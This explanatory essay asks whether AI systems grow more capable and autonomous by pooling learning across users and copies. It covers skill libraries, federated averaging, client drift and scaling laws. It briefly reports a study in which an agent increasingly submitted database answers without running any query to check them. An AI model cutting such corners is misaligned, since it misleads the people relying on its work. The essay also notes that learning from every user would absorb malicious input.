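# Whether AI systems become more capable and autonomous by pooling what they learn across users and machines

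## What it means for AI systems to pool what they learn

Pooled learning means that what one running copy of an AI system or its user finds out changes how other copies behave later. Most assistants in use today do little of it. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room, and the booking site rejects a valid date as invalid. After six attempts, the assistant works out that the site requires the billing postcode first, and it completes the booking. The next day, another user asks the same assistant to book a room on the same site. Without pooled learning, the copy handling that request gets the same error and has to work out the solution again.

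The model behind an AI assistant is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer freezes them at release. After that, praising or correcting the model in a chat does not change them, as the online publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Millions of people can use running copies of the model at once, all with identical weights, and by default no copy has access to what happens in another's session.

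The assistant in the example is also an agent, a model that acts in several steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on lasting memory in agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing what it learned. Some assistants keep notes in a database outside the model, but each user's notes serve only that user. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built at Alibaba for passing fixes between users, reports the same problem in office work. An agent gets a data-processing job to run after several rounds of trial and error over argument formats, and the next user's agent then repeats them.

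Developers could in principle keep updating a model's weights, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, also cite the cost of training infrastructure and the need for new evaluation and safety checks with every update. They sell a memory product that leaves the weights unchanged, so they have an incentive to emphasize these drawbacks, but Transformer, which has no such commercial interest, gives much the same account of the forgetting and the expense.

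Continual learning is learning that continues after release without the loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines it for agents as using past attempts and feedback to update the weights, the stored state around the model, or both. Pooling also requires that what is learned from one user or machine be available to others. An assistant that kept perfect notes on one user for ten years would be learning continually, but it would not be pooling if those notes never helped anyone else.

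### Three places to put the experience

The developer could get the postcode fix to him by updating the model's weights. It would collect sessions in which bookings failed and succeeded, train the model on them and send the new weights to every copy. Doing this repeatedly, with rewards drawn from current live use, is online reinforcement learning, and a few products already work this way. Because the copies share the same weights, a change computed from one copy's experience can be applied to all the others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's argument about learning in parallel starts from this fact.

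A lesson can also reach other users as text. A person or program writes down "on this site, enter the postcode before the dates", and other copies of the AI load the note when they open the site. A shared store of such written procedures is called a skill library, and using it doesn't change the model's weights. In Ma and colleagues' system, users' agents upload their sessions, and a separate agent sorts them by the skill used. It compares the sessions where a skill worked with those where it failed, then rewrites the skill. Idle machines test the new version against the old one overnight, and the new version goes out to all users the next day only if it does better.

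The stuck copy could also ask another agent for help. Agents can exchange messages or files while they work, which is run-time cooperation, and nothing need be kept after the task ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes protocols such as Google's A2A, which let one agent find out what another offers, hand over a job and follow its progress. According to the review, such an exchange keeps work going and becomes memory only when something writes it to a lasting store.

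| | Weights | Shared text | Messages during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months, since someone must gather sessions, train and test | The next task, once the note is in the store | Within the task |
| Cost | High for each update, little for each use | Little for each update, but the model reads the text again at every use | Time and reading on both sides, every time |
| What it can carry | Facts, and also habits that resist description | Whatever fits into words or code, and into the model's context | The state of the job: partial results, requests, warnings |
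| Can people read it? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if the operator keeps logs |
| Can people undo it? | By going back to earlier weights, which loses the other lessons too | By editing or deleting the note, though traces can linger | No lasting lesson to undo, but actions already taken stand |

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn through its weights and how much through its context, the text it has before it as it works. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave one small open model four streams of related tasks, 109 in all, set in a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The model solved 28.8 per cent of the tasks without any learning and 37.0 per cent with the better of two methods for updating its weights. The other method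 left it slightly worse than no learning. When the researchers instead replayed its own earlier attempts in its context, it solved 49.4 per cent, and combining replay with weight updates raised that to 51.6 per cent.

This was a single agent learning from its own history, so the figures don't directly measure pooling, and replayed transcripts are cruder than written skills. The figures do suggest that agents learn faster from text than from weight updates when experience is scarce. On the longest stream, 44 database tasks, weight updates had caught up, scoring 33.1 per cent against 32.7 for text. This may be a sign that weight updates catch up when there is more experience to learn from, or it may be noise.

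*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to take the hint seriously. It compares stored text to a diary, which helps only a person who opens it at the right page. Its formal argument assumes a field with *k* basic concepts in which every task combines two of them, so there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible tasks. A frozen model with a store of solved examples gets the stored combinations right and at most a share *a* of the unseen ones. To reach an overall accuracy *t*, the store must hold at least (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of all combinations.

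With 100 concepts there are 4,950 possible pairs. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right, it needs 3,960 stored examples to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and that number grows with the square of the number of concepts. A model that learns the combining rule in its weights can need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is. The size of this gap depends on *a*, the share of unseen pairs the model gets right. Xu and colleagues grant that the gap closes if the model can pick up the rule from a few examples in its context, and they have not tested their claim on leading models with equal computing power for both approaches. Whether or not the claim holds, the postcode fix loses nothing by being stored as text, because it is only one sentence long.

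*Route to Remember* (2026) moves a user's facts into the model's weights because text memory uses compute on every turn. The resulting system handled recent material well, but it lost facts as they aged and could not tell when it had never recorded a fact. The paper proposes putting recurring and widely shared knowledge in the weights and keeping a text store beside them for checking. Under that plan, the postcode fix would start as a text note and later become part of the model if the site keeps its quirk.

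Text has a clearer advantage over weight updates when people need to read or undo what a system has learned. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday. No one can say where in the weights it is stored, which also makes it hard to delete. A skill file contains readable instructions, scripts and limits of use, and *SkillsVote* (2026) considers it auditable and versionable for that reason. Text can also be used by a different model, whereas a weight update fits only the model it came from. When Tablan and colleagues gave two models from different companies each other's notes, both did better than without notes.

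Although people can undo a text entry, Ding and colleagues found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of their 435 works. They also point out that a deleted entry can remain in summaries and cached prompts. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skill files on the code-sharing site GitHub, likewise found verification and recovery underdeveloped.

### Lookups, preferences and new versions

Three familiar things look like pooled learning and mostly are not. One is web search. The man's copy might find a forum post about the postcode, but a person wrote that post, and it would have been there if no copy of the assistant had ever run. (Had the woman's copy written it, this would be pooled learning by way of a public page. The border is that thin.)

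Remembering a user's preferences is different from learning a procedure, because the preferences apply only to that user. If a woman likes a quiet room on a low floor, an agent should use that fact only when acting for her. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system based on this distinction. Agents share procedures that indicate which preferences to check, and each agent looks up those preferences in its own user's memory. When agents could also see other users' preferences, some applied the wrong person's, even though the preferences were clearly labelled. With this added access, all four models scored lower on a coding test than they did with ShareMem.

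Training a new version on old chats is hard to classify, because one user's experience then affects everyone through the weights, and the difference from online reinforcement learning is one of degree. Usually, though, the copies in service never change. The developer retrains on the earlier material plus the new, which is slow and expensive, then tests the result and releases it as a new product. Separating this from pooled learning is also practical, because the developer has just trained for the new version's abilities and had the chance to test them. If new versions counted as pooled learning, it would be nearly impossible to ask whether pooling takes a system past what its developer tested.

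### Three questions and a test

That last question is one of three that people tend to conflate when they discuss pooling. The first is whether pooling makes systems more capable, so that more bookings go through. The second is whether it makes them more autonomous, meaning able to complete longer and more varied tasks without human help. Whether a system chooses its own goals is a separate matter. The third is whether pooling takes systems beyond their original design, meaning the abilities that developers trained for and tested before release.

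Pooling can affect capability and autonomy differently. When Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed past attempts to their agent, it finished more tasks on its own in all four environments. In the code repository and the database, however, it submitted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and in the database it increasingly submitted answers without running any query to look at the data. Operators can also require human approval for particular tools or actions, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* notes, so a shared pool might increase what an agent could do unaided without changing what it is allowed to do.

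The postcode fix adds a fact to an ability the assistant already had. A working procedure for contesting refused refunds would instead add an ability that nobody at the developer had trained for or tested. Pooling text doesn't change the model's weights, so without the store the assistant would have only the abilities it had at release. Whether the system has gone beyond its original design therefore depends on whether the store counts as part of it. It probably should, since users deal with the model and the store together.

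For any of these questions, improvement with use is weak evidence by itself. The relevant measure is the pooling gain, which is how much better a system does with the experience of many users or machines than with that of one. Suppose a thousand people each use a copy of an AI system to book rooms on the same site every week. The site has twelve quirks, and a regular user runs into all of them within two months. In that time, copies that keep notes only for their own user go from completing 60 per cent of bookings to 85 per cent, and so do copies that share one store of notes. The company can truthfully announce a rise of 25 points, but the pooling gain at two months is zero. The gain depends on when it is measured, and it would have been positive in the first week because a thousand users find twelve quirks very quickly.

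Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They divided recorded web tasks among 20 simulated users and changed only which user owned which task. When a user's own history included nothing from the website a task used, shared experience raised the rate of correct steps by 4.10 percentage points compared with the user's own notes. The gain was 1.30 points when the user's history covered the website for about half the tasks. When the history covered the website for nearly all of them, shared experience lowered the rate by 0.13 points.

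The result of the comparison also depends on how much experience the single user gets. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their records reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, and a lone agent needed 500 questions to match them. The pool clearly outperformed a lone agent with 50 questions but not one with 500, which is perhaps unsurprising, since all ten agents worked through the same 50 questions in different orders. Pooling saved the agents time, but to show that the variety of many users teaches something that one user's repetition cannot, a pool would have to beat a lone agent with the same total experience.

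## Why copies of one model can learn in parallel

The ten agents in that experiment saved time because they could work in parallel and read one another's records. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that digital systems can go further by merging what they have learned directly in their weights, which people cannot do.

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, begins with hardware. A digital computer uses a lot of energy and needs precise manufacture, but in return the same model runs on any number of machines and survives the loss of any one of them. The alternative is what he calls mortal computation. A low-power analogue device could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, as biology does, but its knowledge would then work only in that device and would die with it. A younger device could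 acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, and Hinton considers education of this kind slow and painful. For digital systems he reasons as follows:

1. Engineers can run many copies of a model on different machines, all with identical weights.
2. Each copy can train on different data.
3. Each copy can compute how the weights should change to take in its own data, and all the copies can then apply the average of those changes.
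4. Every copy therefore gains something from what all of them saw, and since the copies are identical again, they can repeat the process.

Hinton gives this as the reason why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Averaging works only because the copies start out identical, so a weight in one copy does the same job as the weight in the same position in every other copy. Two brains don't match up this way, and neither do two networks that start from different random numbers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) showed this with pairs of small networks for reading handwritten digits. The two networks were trained on separate sets of 600 examples, and then their weights were averaged. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different weights, but when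 they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network.

In a July 2025 interview, available in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their gradients, which specify how much to change each weight and in which direction. On the Big Technology podcast, in a passage from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he gave a lower figure of about a trillion bits per exchange, which is still as many as ten billion sentences carry.

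Averaging also keeps the combined result small, since the average of ten thousand changes takes up no more room than a single change. A copy can therefore take in the results of ten thousand others as easily as those of one, whereas a person would have to listen to all ten thousand people to learn from them.

A Korean critique of Hinton, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), disputes that the copies are identical. Different chips and driver versions round numbers differently, so two machines running the same model often produce slightly different results. These differences are real but probably matter little for the argument. McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading models had each gone through 240 updates on different data before averaging, so they must have differed by far more than rounding errors.

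The critique is stronger on speed. Hinton has compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. His argument describes well how a developer trains a model on many machines. Copies could also share what they learn this way after release, but few do, because the weights of most released models are frozen.

### Averaging one weight by hand

McMahan and colleagues at Google developed the classic method for such averaging. They wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps without collecting what people typed or photographed, so they left the data on the phones and sent the model there instead. They named the approach federated learning and the algorithm federated averaging.

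In each round, a server picks some of the phones at random, a tenth of them in most of the experiments, and sends them the current weights. Each phone trains the model on its own data for one or more passes and sends back the updated weights. The server averages these, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Take a single weight that starts at 1.0, and only two copies. Training on copy A's 100 examples raises the weight by 0.4, and training on copy B's 300 examples lowers it by 0.2. The average change is

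(100 × 0.4 + 300 × (−0.2)) / 400 = (40 − 60) / 400 = −0.05

so both copies continue with a weight of 0.95. A's examples called for 1.4, and A is now further from that than when it began. B's examples have outvoted A's.

If the server had counted the two copies equally, the average change would have been +0.1 and the weight would have gone up. The direction of the change therefore depended on the weighting rule, which somebody has to choose. Hinton called the averaging "very democratic" on the podcast, but federated averaging weights each copy by the number of examples it learned from, so heavy users have more influence than light ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to do well on the typical request, but less so if a light user has discovered something that everybody needs.

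OhmyNews cites this kind of conflict, in which data on two servers, A and B, push the same weight in opposite directions, as a reason to doubt the whole scheme. Averaging resolves the conflict but may discard what A learned. It is harder to say how often this happens. In practice, a lesson is spread over a great many weights, and B's data may leave most of them unchanged, in which case much of A's lesson survives.

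However, averaging dilutes what a single copy learns. Suppose a thousand copies with equal amounts of data take part, and only one has used the booking site with the postcode quirk. Its +0.4 becomes +0.0004 in the shared model, even if no other copy's data push the value the other way. The fix would need to turn up in many copies, or over many rounds, before the shared model behaved differently.

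### When averaging is exact, and when the copies drift

Copies lose nothing by training apart if they start from the same weights and each takes a single step of gradient descent (a small move in the direction that reduces its error fastest). The weighted average of the results is then exactly what one machine holding all the data would have computed, because the slope of the average error is the average of the copies' slopes.

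To see this with the two copies from before, let A's average error at weight *w* be (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at 3, and let B's be ½(*w* + 1)², which is lowest at −1. At *w* = 1 the slopes are −4 and +2. With a step size of 0.1, A's weight goes up by 0.4 and B's goes down by 0.2, as in the example. A single machine with all 400 examples would calculate a slope of ¼ × (−4) + ¾ × 2 = 0.5 and lower the weight by 0.05, the same as the weighted average of the two copies' changes. If the copies average their weights this way after every step, the weight settles at 0.6, the best value for the combined data.

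Averaging after every step is expensive, though. The copies have to exchange a change for every weight and wait for one another each time, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, describe this as a growing bottleneck now that developers spread training over several data centres. The usual remedy is to let each copy take many steps by itself before the next averaging. Then the result is no longer exact:

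| Steps each copy takes alone | Copy A | Copy B | Weighted average | One machine with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 0.895 | 0.906 |
| 10 | 2.79 | −0.30 | 0.469 | 0.705 |
| Until neither improves | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

The discrepancy appears at the second step, because from then on each copy computes its slope at a different weight. In the last row, each copy has fitted its own data perfectly, but the average of their weights fits the combined data slightly worse than the starting weight did (an error of 2.625, compared with 2.5 at the start and a minimum possible of 2.4). More rounds of the same kind don't help, because from the average of 0.0, A goes back to 3 and B to −1.

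Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift. They prove that it can slow federated averaging even when every copy takes part in every round and uses all of its data, which removes any randomness. For the problems in their proof, the remaining error shrinks no faster than one over the square of the number of rounds, and reducing it to a hundredth takes at least ten times as many rounds. The size of the effect depends on how much the copies' gradients differ. Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow learning.

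Their remedy is to have each copy correct its own bias as it trains. At the best shared weight, 0.6, A's slope is −4.8 and B's is +1.6, and the two cancel once the server weights them by number of examples. If each copy subtracts its own slope at 0.6 from every slope it computes, A's slope becomes 2(*w* − 0.6) and B's becomes *w* − 0.6. Both copies then move toward 0.6, however long they train alone. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes this as the ideal correction because it brings all copies to the same optimum. Nobody knows these figures in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from the copies' earlier gradients, and each copy has to keep its estimate from one round to the next.

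The correction removes the drift, but the best weight for A's data is still 3, and A still gets 0.6. Where the best behaviour differs between two users' data, a single set of shared weights has to be a compromise, however good the averaging method.

The effect of drift varies widely in practice. McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds their larger digit reader needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy. When they shuffled the data so that every simulated phone held a similar mix of digits, long local training cut the number from 626 to as few as 18. When most phones held only two different digits, it cut the number from 483 to 173 at best, and some settings needed more rounds than averaging after every step.

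In a second test in the same paper, McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and gave each simulated phone the lines of one speaking role. Their best setting needed 41 rounds on this uneven data and 192 on a shuffled, evenly divided version. They suspect that the long roles helped, since a phone with a lot of text gains more from training on its own. So differences between users don't always slow the learning, and an artificial split into pairs of digits may be a poor guide to the data real users would produce.

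Still, the problem hasn't gone away. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), which is about forecasting electricity demand for users with dissimilar habits, judges federated averaging and its common variants insufficient for such data. The same worry turns up in the training of language models. He and colleagues start from DiLoCo, a method in which each worker takes a fixed number of steps between averagings, and they adjust that number as training proceeds. To do so they measure how far the copies have moved and how much of the movement survives the averaging. Their measure for the second, with *N* copies, is

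*C* = *N* × (squared length of the average change) / (average squared length of the changes)

If all copies move identically, *C* equals *N*. If their movements are unrelated, it is about 1, and if they cancel out, it is 0. For the changes of +0.4 and −0.2 in the example, *C* is 0.2 out of a possible 2, so most of the movement cancels. When *C* falls below its usual level in a training run, or the copies move further than expected, the method averages them sooner. In tests with models of 215 million and 8 billion parameters, it needed 27 per cent fewer averagings than DiLoCo without a loss in training performance. The smaller model trained on one standard collection of web text. Users' sessions would probably differ from one another more than parts of such a collection do, so copies learning from them could train separately for less time between averagings.

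Drift is mostly a problem when data have to stay where they are, on phones or in hospitals, or when the links between machines are slow. But when an assistant runs in its developer's data centre, its sessions already pass through the developer's machines. If users' agreements allow it, the developer can gather the sessions, shuffle them and train on them as if they had all come from one machine. That avoids drift, although B's examples would still outweigh A's.

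### How much one exchange can teach

Hinton's trillion bits measure the size of the message, and a message that large can still contain little information about the data. McMahan and colleagues note in their discussion of privacy that a weight change generally contains much less information than the data it came from. It can never contain more, because computing something from data can't add information about them.

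At Hinton's rate of 100 bits a sentence, a copy that has a 500-sentence session with a user receives 50,000 bits. The copy can use the session to compute a change for each of a trillion weights, but those changes contain no new information beyond the 50,000 bits, because any other copy with the same starting weights, transcript and training procedure could compute the same changes itself. To exchange a trillion bits of new information at this rate, the copies would have to read ten billion sentences between them. Ten thousand copies could do this by reading a million sentences each, which is plausible in training before release. A single copy that learns to enter the postcode first on a booking site has far less new information to share.

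Copies of one model still have some of the advantage Hinton describes. Copies that receive a weight change don't have to repeat the work of learning from the transcript, as a person reading it would. The weight change can also carry habits that nobody has put into words, while human experts often can't describe what they do well enough for others to copy it. The ratio of ten billion to one is a poor measure of how large these benefits are.

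In an essay on mortal computation, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár raises a different objection, that parallel learning helps little if each interaction teaches a network far less than it would teach a person. A traveller who fails six times on the booking site and then succeeds will remember the trick the next day, whereas a network that makes one small weight change after the same session may behave exactly as before. If so, even a thousand copies that share their changes perfectly have only very small changes to share.

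There is an obvious reply, which is that large numbers can make up for poor learning. Say that a person learns one whole lesson from each of 20 encounters a day, and that a network gets a thousandth of a lesson from each of ten million sessions. The network then takes in the equivalent of 10,000 lessons a day, or 500 times as much as the person, despite being a thousand times worse at learning from each encounter. I think this is the best answer to Huszár

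This works only for lessons that recur in many sessions. If the network learns a thousandth of a lesson from each session, it needs about a thousand failed bookings on the same site to learn the postcode fix. A lesson that comes up once has almost no effect on the network, however valuable it is.

In an exchange with the interviewer Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Hinton points out that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet know far more than any person. He infers that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. This shows that networks store knowledge compactly, but Huszár's objection about efficiency concerns how much a network learns from each experience. A chatbot has read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it could know more than a person while learning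 much less from each page.

Learning through weights can be slow, as older experiments show. In one of McMahan and colleagues' baselines, an image classifier reached 86 per cent accuracy after 197,500 updates on batches of 100 images, which meant going through each of its 50,000 training images about 395 times. The network was small and trained from scratch, and a large model that has already learned a great deal should need fewer repetitions.

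More recent evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. The agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested gained much less from weight updates than from having its earlier attempts in its context. A result from one small model isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with Huszár's objection as it applies to weights, and it suggests that using text could avoid the problem.

Copies therefore cannot use the trillion-bit exchange to share what they learn quickly in context. A copy that works out the postcode fix in its context can pass it on at once, but only as text, at roughly Hinton's hundred bits a sentence. Identical copies still have an advantage over people, because a note can reach all of them within seconds, and they will all read it if the software loads it automatically. A developer can later train the accumulated notes into the weights, but this brings back the slow learning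 and the outvoting.

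## How much each additional user or machine should add

Whether copies share notes or weight changes, a new user adds to the pool only by encountering something that other users haven't, or have encountered too rarely for the system to learn. Theory gives a rough estimate of how often that happens. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, except where a named study measured them.

### Events too rare for one person

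A refund form might fail only for customers whose bank has just merged with another, which might happen once in 10 million interactions. A person who has 20 interactions a day with an assistant would encounter this failure on average once every 500,000 days, or about 1,370 years. Across 100 million such users, it would happen about 200 times a day.

This is the strongest case for pooling, because a single user's copy can't replace it by keeping careful notes. Most users will never encounter the event, and the few who do won't encounter it twice, so their own notes never help them. Even if a network needs a thousand examples to learn a lesson by updating its weights, the system collects them in five days.

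A single such fix is worth almost nothing to the average user, though, who needs it once in 1,370 years. The argument depends on there being many kinds of rare event. A million kinds, each as rare as the refund failure, would make up a tenth of all interactions. The average user would meet two a day, nearly always of a kind they hadn't met before. Real usage does seem to have a long tail of rare events. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, trained models on shoppers' searches, views, clicks and purchases, with about 100 million distinct actions in the catalogue. In about a billion training events, much of the tail still appeared only once or twice.

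A person or program also has to notice the event. Two hundred failures among 2 billion interactions a day are easy to miss unless the developer sorts failed sessions by cause. A user who gives up on a refund may leave no sign of what went wrong.

### Repetition

Most of what users do is ordinary, and their experiences overlap. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the experiences of any two users correlate by *r*, then an average over *N* users is only as reliable as an average over

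*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent users. To see why, let each user's experience have variance *v*. With independent users, the variance of the average is *v*/*N*. Correlation adds a term for every pair of users and raises the variance to *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*, which is what the smaller number of independent users would give.

With *r* = 0.01, a hundred users provide about as much information as 50 independent ones, a thousand as much as 91, and ten thousand as much as 99. The limit is 1/*r*, here 100, however many users are added. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each user but not what they have in common. If everyone books rooms on the same few sites in the same month, a bad month for those sites distorts all the sessions, and adding another thousand users can't correct it.

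The limit matters for common tasks because every user's sessions provide information about what the system is estimating, and a few hundred users already supply most of it. The system can learn from a rare event only if it happens, and the expected number of occurrences grows in proportion to *N* whatever the correlation. On average, a hundred users would encounter the refund failure once in nearly 14 years, and ten thousand would encounter it every 50 days. That increase in users makes the failure appear a hundred times as often, but only doubles the effective number for the common task. Correlation can still bunch the occurrences. If one merger strands thousands of customers in an afternoon, the pool may go a long time without an example and then receive thousands that teach the same lesson.

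Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, looked for the point where additional records from the Chinese payment service Alipay mostly repeat earlier ones. Their models condensed each person's behaviour into a string of numbers, which they tested on tasks such as advertising and fraud control. Quality levelled off beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history. They attribute this to daily routine, which makes records accumulate faster than new information. Doubling the model's size barely helped, but quality kept improving when they compressed the repetitive records into short codes before training, so the plateau depended partly on how the models processed the data.

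*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) reports a far earlier plateau on a much narrower task, writing short portraits of users from their activity logs. Gains were clear up to 500 training users and marginal from 500 to 1,000.

Abdou (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, found that programs that suggest films or products showed no plateau in performance as the data grew. Across 11 public datasets and samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions, the largest sample gave the best result in about three quarters of cases. However, each sample preserved every user's share of the total, so a larger sample also gave the programs a longer history for each user. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of more people with the benefit of knowing each person better, and only the first is a gain from pooling.

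### How quickly error falls with data

Averaged over many tasks, the return on data usually follows a power law. Part of a model's error is irreducible, because no amount of data makes it possible to predict, for example, a stranger's next word perfectly. More data reduces only the rest. If this reducible part is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.1, ten times the data removes about a fifth of it (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79), and halving it takes 1,024 times the data.

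Suppose every user contributes the same amount of data. Going from one user to ten removes 21 per cent of the reducible error left by one user's data. Going from 10 million users to 100 million removes only 4 per cent of that original error, although it adds 90 million people instead of nine. With all 100 million users, 16 per cent of the original error remains, and most of the reduction came from the early users.

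These results depend heavily on the exponent, and researchers disagree about where it comes from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive it from the text itself. A model can use a word far back in a passage only when it has enough data to distinguish the weak correlation between distant words from chance. Suppose this correlation falls with distance *n* as *n*^−β. Sampling noise falls with the amount of data *P* as *P*^(−1/2), so the model can use about the last *P*^(1/(2β)) words. If the uncertainty about the next word falls with the length *n* of usable context as *n*^−γ, the reducible error falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

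They measured β and γ in a collection of simple stories and in Wikipedia articles, and predicted exponents of 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for the articles. Small language models they trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions. The useful context in these tests reached only a few tens of words, so it is unclear whether the theory holds for the largest models.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent is about one third for all current language models, whatever text they are trained on. They trace it to softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. They cite measurements on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which gave 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later refit. They also argue that the number of update steps limits training before the amount of data does, and that once the data are varied enough,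 further passes over the same data might work as well as new data. Extra users would then matter mainly for the variety of data they bring.

The lowest figure comes from *LUMOS* (2025), which presents a model for predicting what users will do next.

| Measurement | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour (*LUMOS*) | 0.048 | 10% | about 1.9 million times |
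| Wikipedia text (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.141 | 28% | about 140 times |
| Simple stories (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.185 | 35% | about 42 times |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | 48% | about 12 times |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.37 | 57% | about 6.5 times |

The *LUMOS* figure is probably too low. The *LUMOS* formula for the effect of model size has no term for irreducible error, and if the fit for data lacks one too, the curve will look flatter than it is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out this term changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in one family of language models.

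Scores on practical tests flatten in much the same way. *Vela* (2026) describes a language model that its developers trained further on records of user behaviour. The first 4,700 examples raised its score on their own benchmark from 51.5 to 59.2, and another 70,000 raised it only to 63.0, although it was still rising. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) reports that extending the training data from 300 days to 500 raised the gain in ranking accuracy from 1.00 to 1.05 per cent.

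Some users can gain a lot even when the average gain is small. According to Liu and Gore, most researchers explain power laws by supposing that some skills come up far more often than others, and that models learn the frequent ones first. If so, the last 4 per cent in the illustration is mostly rare events like the refund failure. Almost nobody needs any particular one of those fixes, but it matters a lot to the few users who do.

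### How much data one update can use

A power law describes how much a model can learn from pooled data, but training on that data also takes time. Each training update averages the gradients from a batch of examples to estimate the direction in which to change the weights. A larger batch makes this estimate less noisy, but once the direction is nearly right, more examples hardly improve it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula for the number of updates, or steps, that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

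steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

The critical batch size is roughly where the noise in the averaged gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the number of examples used, and the two costs pull against each other:

| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
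| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Making the batch ten times the critical size cuts the number of updates only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, and uses 5.5 times as many examples. Suppose a skill takes at least 1,000 updates and the developer needs two hours to train, test and release each one. At the critical batch size, the model acquires the skill in 167 days. Ten times as many sessions per update shorten this to 92 days, and no number of users can bring it below 83. More users can still fill each batch sooner, which helps if the developer would otherwise wait for data.

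The critical batch varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues describe a range from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of game steps for agents playing the video game Dota 2. They estimated it from the gradient noise, but Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found this shortcut unreliable, with estimates several orders of magnitude too low on two language models. They instead measured the critical batch directly, by branching off short training runs with different batch sizes. The critical batch began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

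Model size made little difference in those measurements, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise ties the number of steps at a given batch size to the amount of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work in which the critical batch size grows as the amount of training data to the power 0.47. With ten times the data, the critical batch size roughly triples, so training at that size still takes more than three times as many updates.

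Reinforcement learning is closer to what a deployed system would do with its users' sessions. Rewards from live use are noisy, and the coding tool Cursor needs large batches to learn from them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. From 64 to 1,024 problems per update, learning per attempt stayed about the same, so doubling the batch roughly halved the number of updates needed. At 2,048 problems this no longer held. They note that correlated samples leave variation that averaging can't remove, which is the repetition limit again. Keeping learning per attempt steady also depended on raising the learning rate along with the batch size. When they doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more attempts to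 reach the same score.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies a different task, reports a plateau at batch sizes of 2,048 and above.

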